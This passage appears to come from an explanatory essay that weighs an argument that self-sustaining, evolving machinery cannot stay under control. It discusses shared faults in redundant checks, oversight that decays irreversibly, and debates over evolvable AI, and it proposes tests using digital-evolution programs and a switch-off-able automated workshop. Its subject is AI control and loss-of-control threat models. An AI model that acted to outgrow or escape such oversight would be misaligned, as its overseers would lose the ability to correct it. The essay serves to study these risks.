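As with separately written programs, shared faults weaken this protection. If 1 per cent of each computer's failures come from a design error that affects all three at once, the majority fails about 13 times in a million. If 10 per cent do, it fails about once in 10,000, and extra copies hardly help. One commenter imagined 100 layers of defence that would all have to fail together. If each layer independently missed one harmful change in ten, together they would miss one in 10¹⁰⁰. But they would all miss a change in something that none of them measures.

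Agreement among the three computers cannot reveal a wrong specification. If they are set to keep a gas below a certain level, and that level turns out to be poisonous, all three will agree on the wrong action. Ellen is right that errors become harder to correct as one moves from stored bits to the behaviour of a trained network, and then to an entire industrial system. At the higher levels, engineers need people or instruments that can judge the outcome independently, such as by measuring whether the air is still safe to breathe.

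### Newer statements and models

*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* lists further problems that Ellen calls unsolvable. The machinery can learn from inputs that nobody could calculate in advance, and it can change through physical effects that its own software does not track. Ellen concludes that the machinery can always learn to cause more effects than a controller can learn to predict. These are reasons to expect incomplete prediction, but they do not establish how likely an unpredicted effect is to be lethal, which Ellen's own test of an acceptably low ceiling requires.

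Researchers had a chance to work on this at the Louisville workshop in June 2025. The programme included a session by Thibaud Veron on toy models of control, and Horizon Omega listed a forthcoming paper by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron on limits to control. The organisers planned to add summaries and findings to the workshop's page, but had not done so as of May 2026.

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (November 2026) presents a formal model of a related problem. In the model, control fails when the capacity for oversight drops below the variety of behaviour that a system actually shows. Oversight then decays at an accelerating rate, and rebuilding it takes far more effort than maintaining it would have. This supports the proponents' fear that a loss of control could be hard to reverse. But the model also puts an upper limit on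 the variety of behaviour, and makes the difficulty of oversight depend on how widely people deploy the system, not on how capable it is. In such a model, the control needed is finite, and people can reduce it. Ellen could object that self-sustaining machinery sets its own scope and keeps acquiring new behaviour.

Biologists and philosophers have begun a separate debate about evolving AI. In *Is evolvable AI a threat?* (April 2026), Victor Müller and colleagues warned that AI systems able to copy themselves and pass on traits could bring about a major transition in evolution. Maarten Boudry replied in July that such AI is "not yet a Darwinian threat". Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also takes Darwinian selection seriously but puts the danger further off than the new work suggests. Ellen agrees that people can select for their own needs while they decide which machines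 to build, as they do with aircraft. The disagreement is about what would happen after people gave up that role.

### How to test the fifth step

A proof of the fifth step would have to express the control needed and the control available in the same units. In the inspection model, it would have to show that every design for self-sustaining, learning machinery eventually produces variants that harm people and spread faster than any inspector could remove them. To matter for policy, it would also have to show that this is likely within centuries.

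A single design for machinery that keeps learning and replacing its parts would refute the claim in its present form, if it came with a sound proof that the cumulative chance of lethal failure stays low. The proof would have to account for wear, shared faults and learned changes, and use realistic assumptions about physics. Such a design might be too expensive for anyone to build, and the practical objection to self-sustaining machines would then remain.

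Experiments could provide weaker evidence. *Evolving AI* (2026) describes programs such as Avida and Tierra, in which pieces of code mutate, copy themselves and compete. Researchers could add a checker that removes unwanted variants, let the code learn and grow inside a sealed computer, and measure how much checking it takes to keep those variants rare. The fifth step would become more credible if the checker needed an ever larger share of the computing power as the system grew and no redesign helped, and less credible if a fixed share, such as a tenth, were enough at every size.

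Ellen argues that evolution in a closed virtual world works differently from evolution in the physical one, so a good result in software would not settle the question. A further test could use a small automated workshop that makes some of its own replacement parts and that people can switch off. Researchers could count how many unplanned changes pass from one generation of equipment to the next, and how many of those the workshop's inspections miss.
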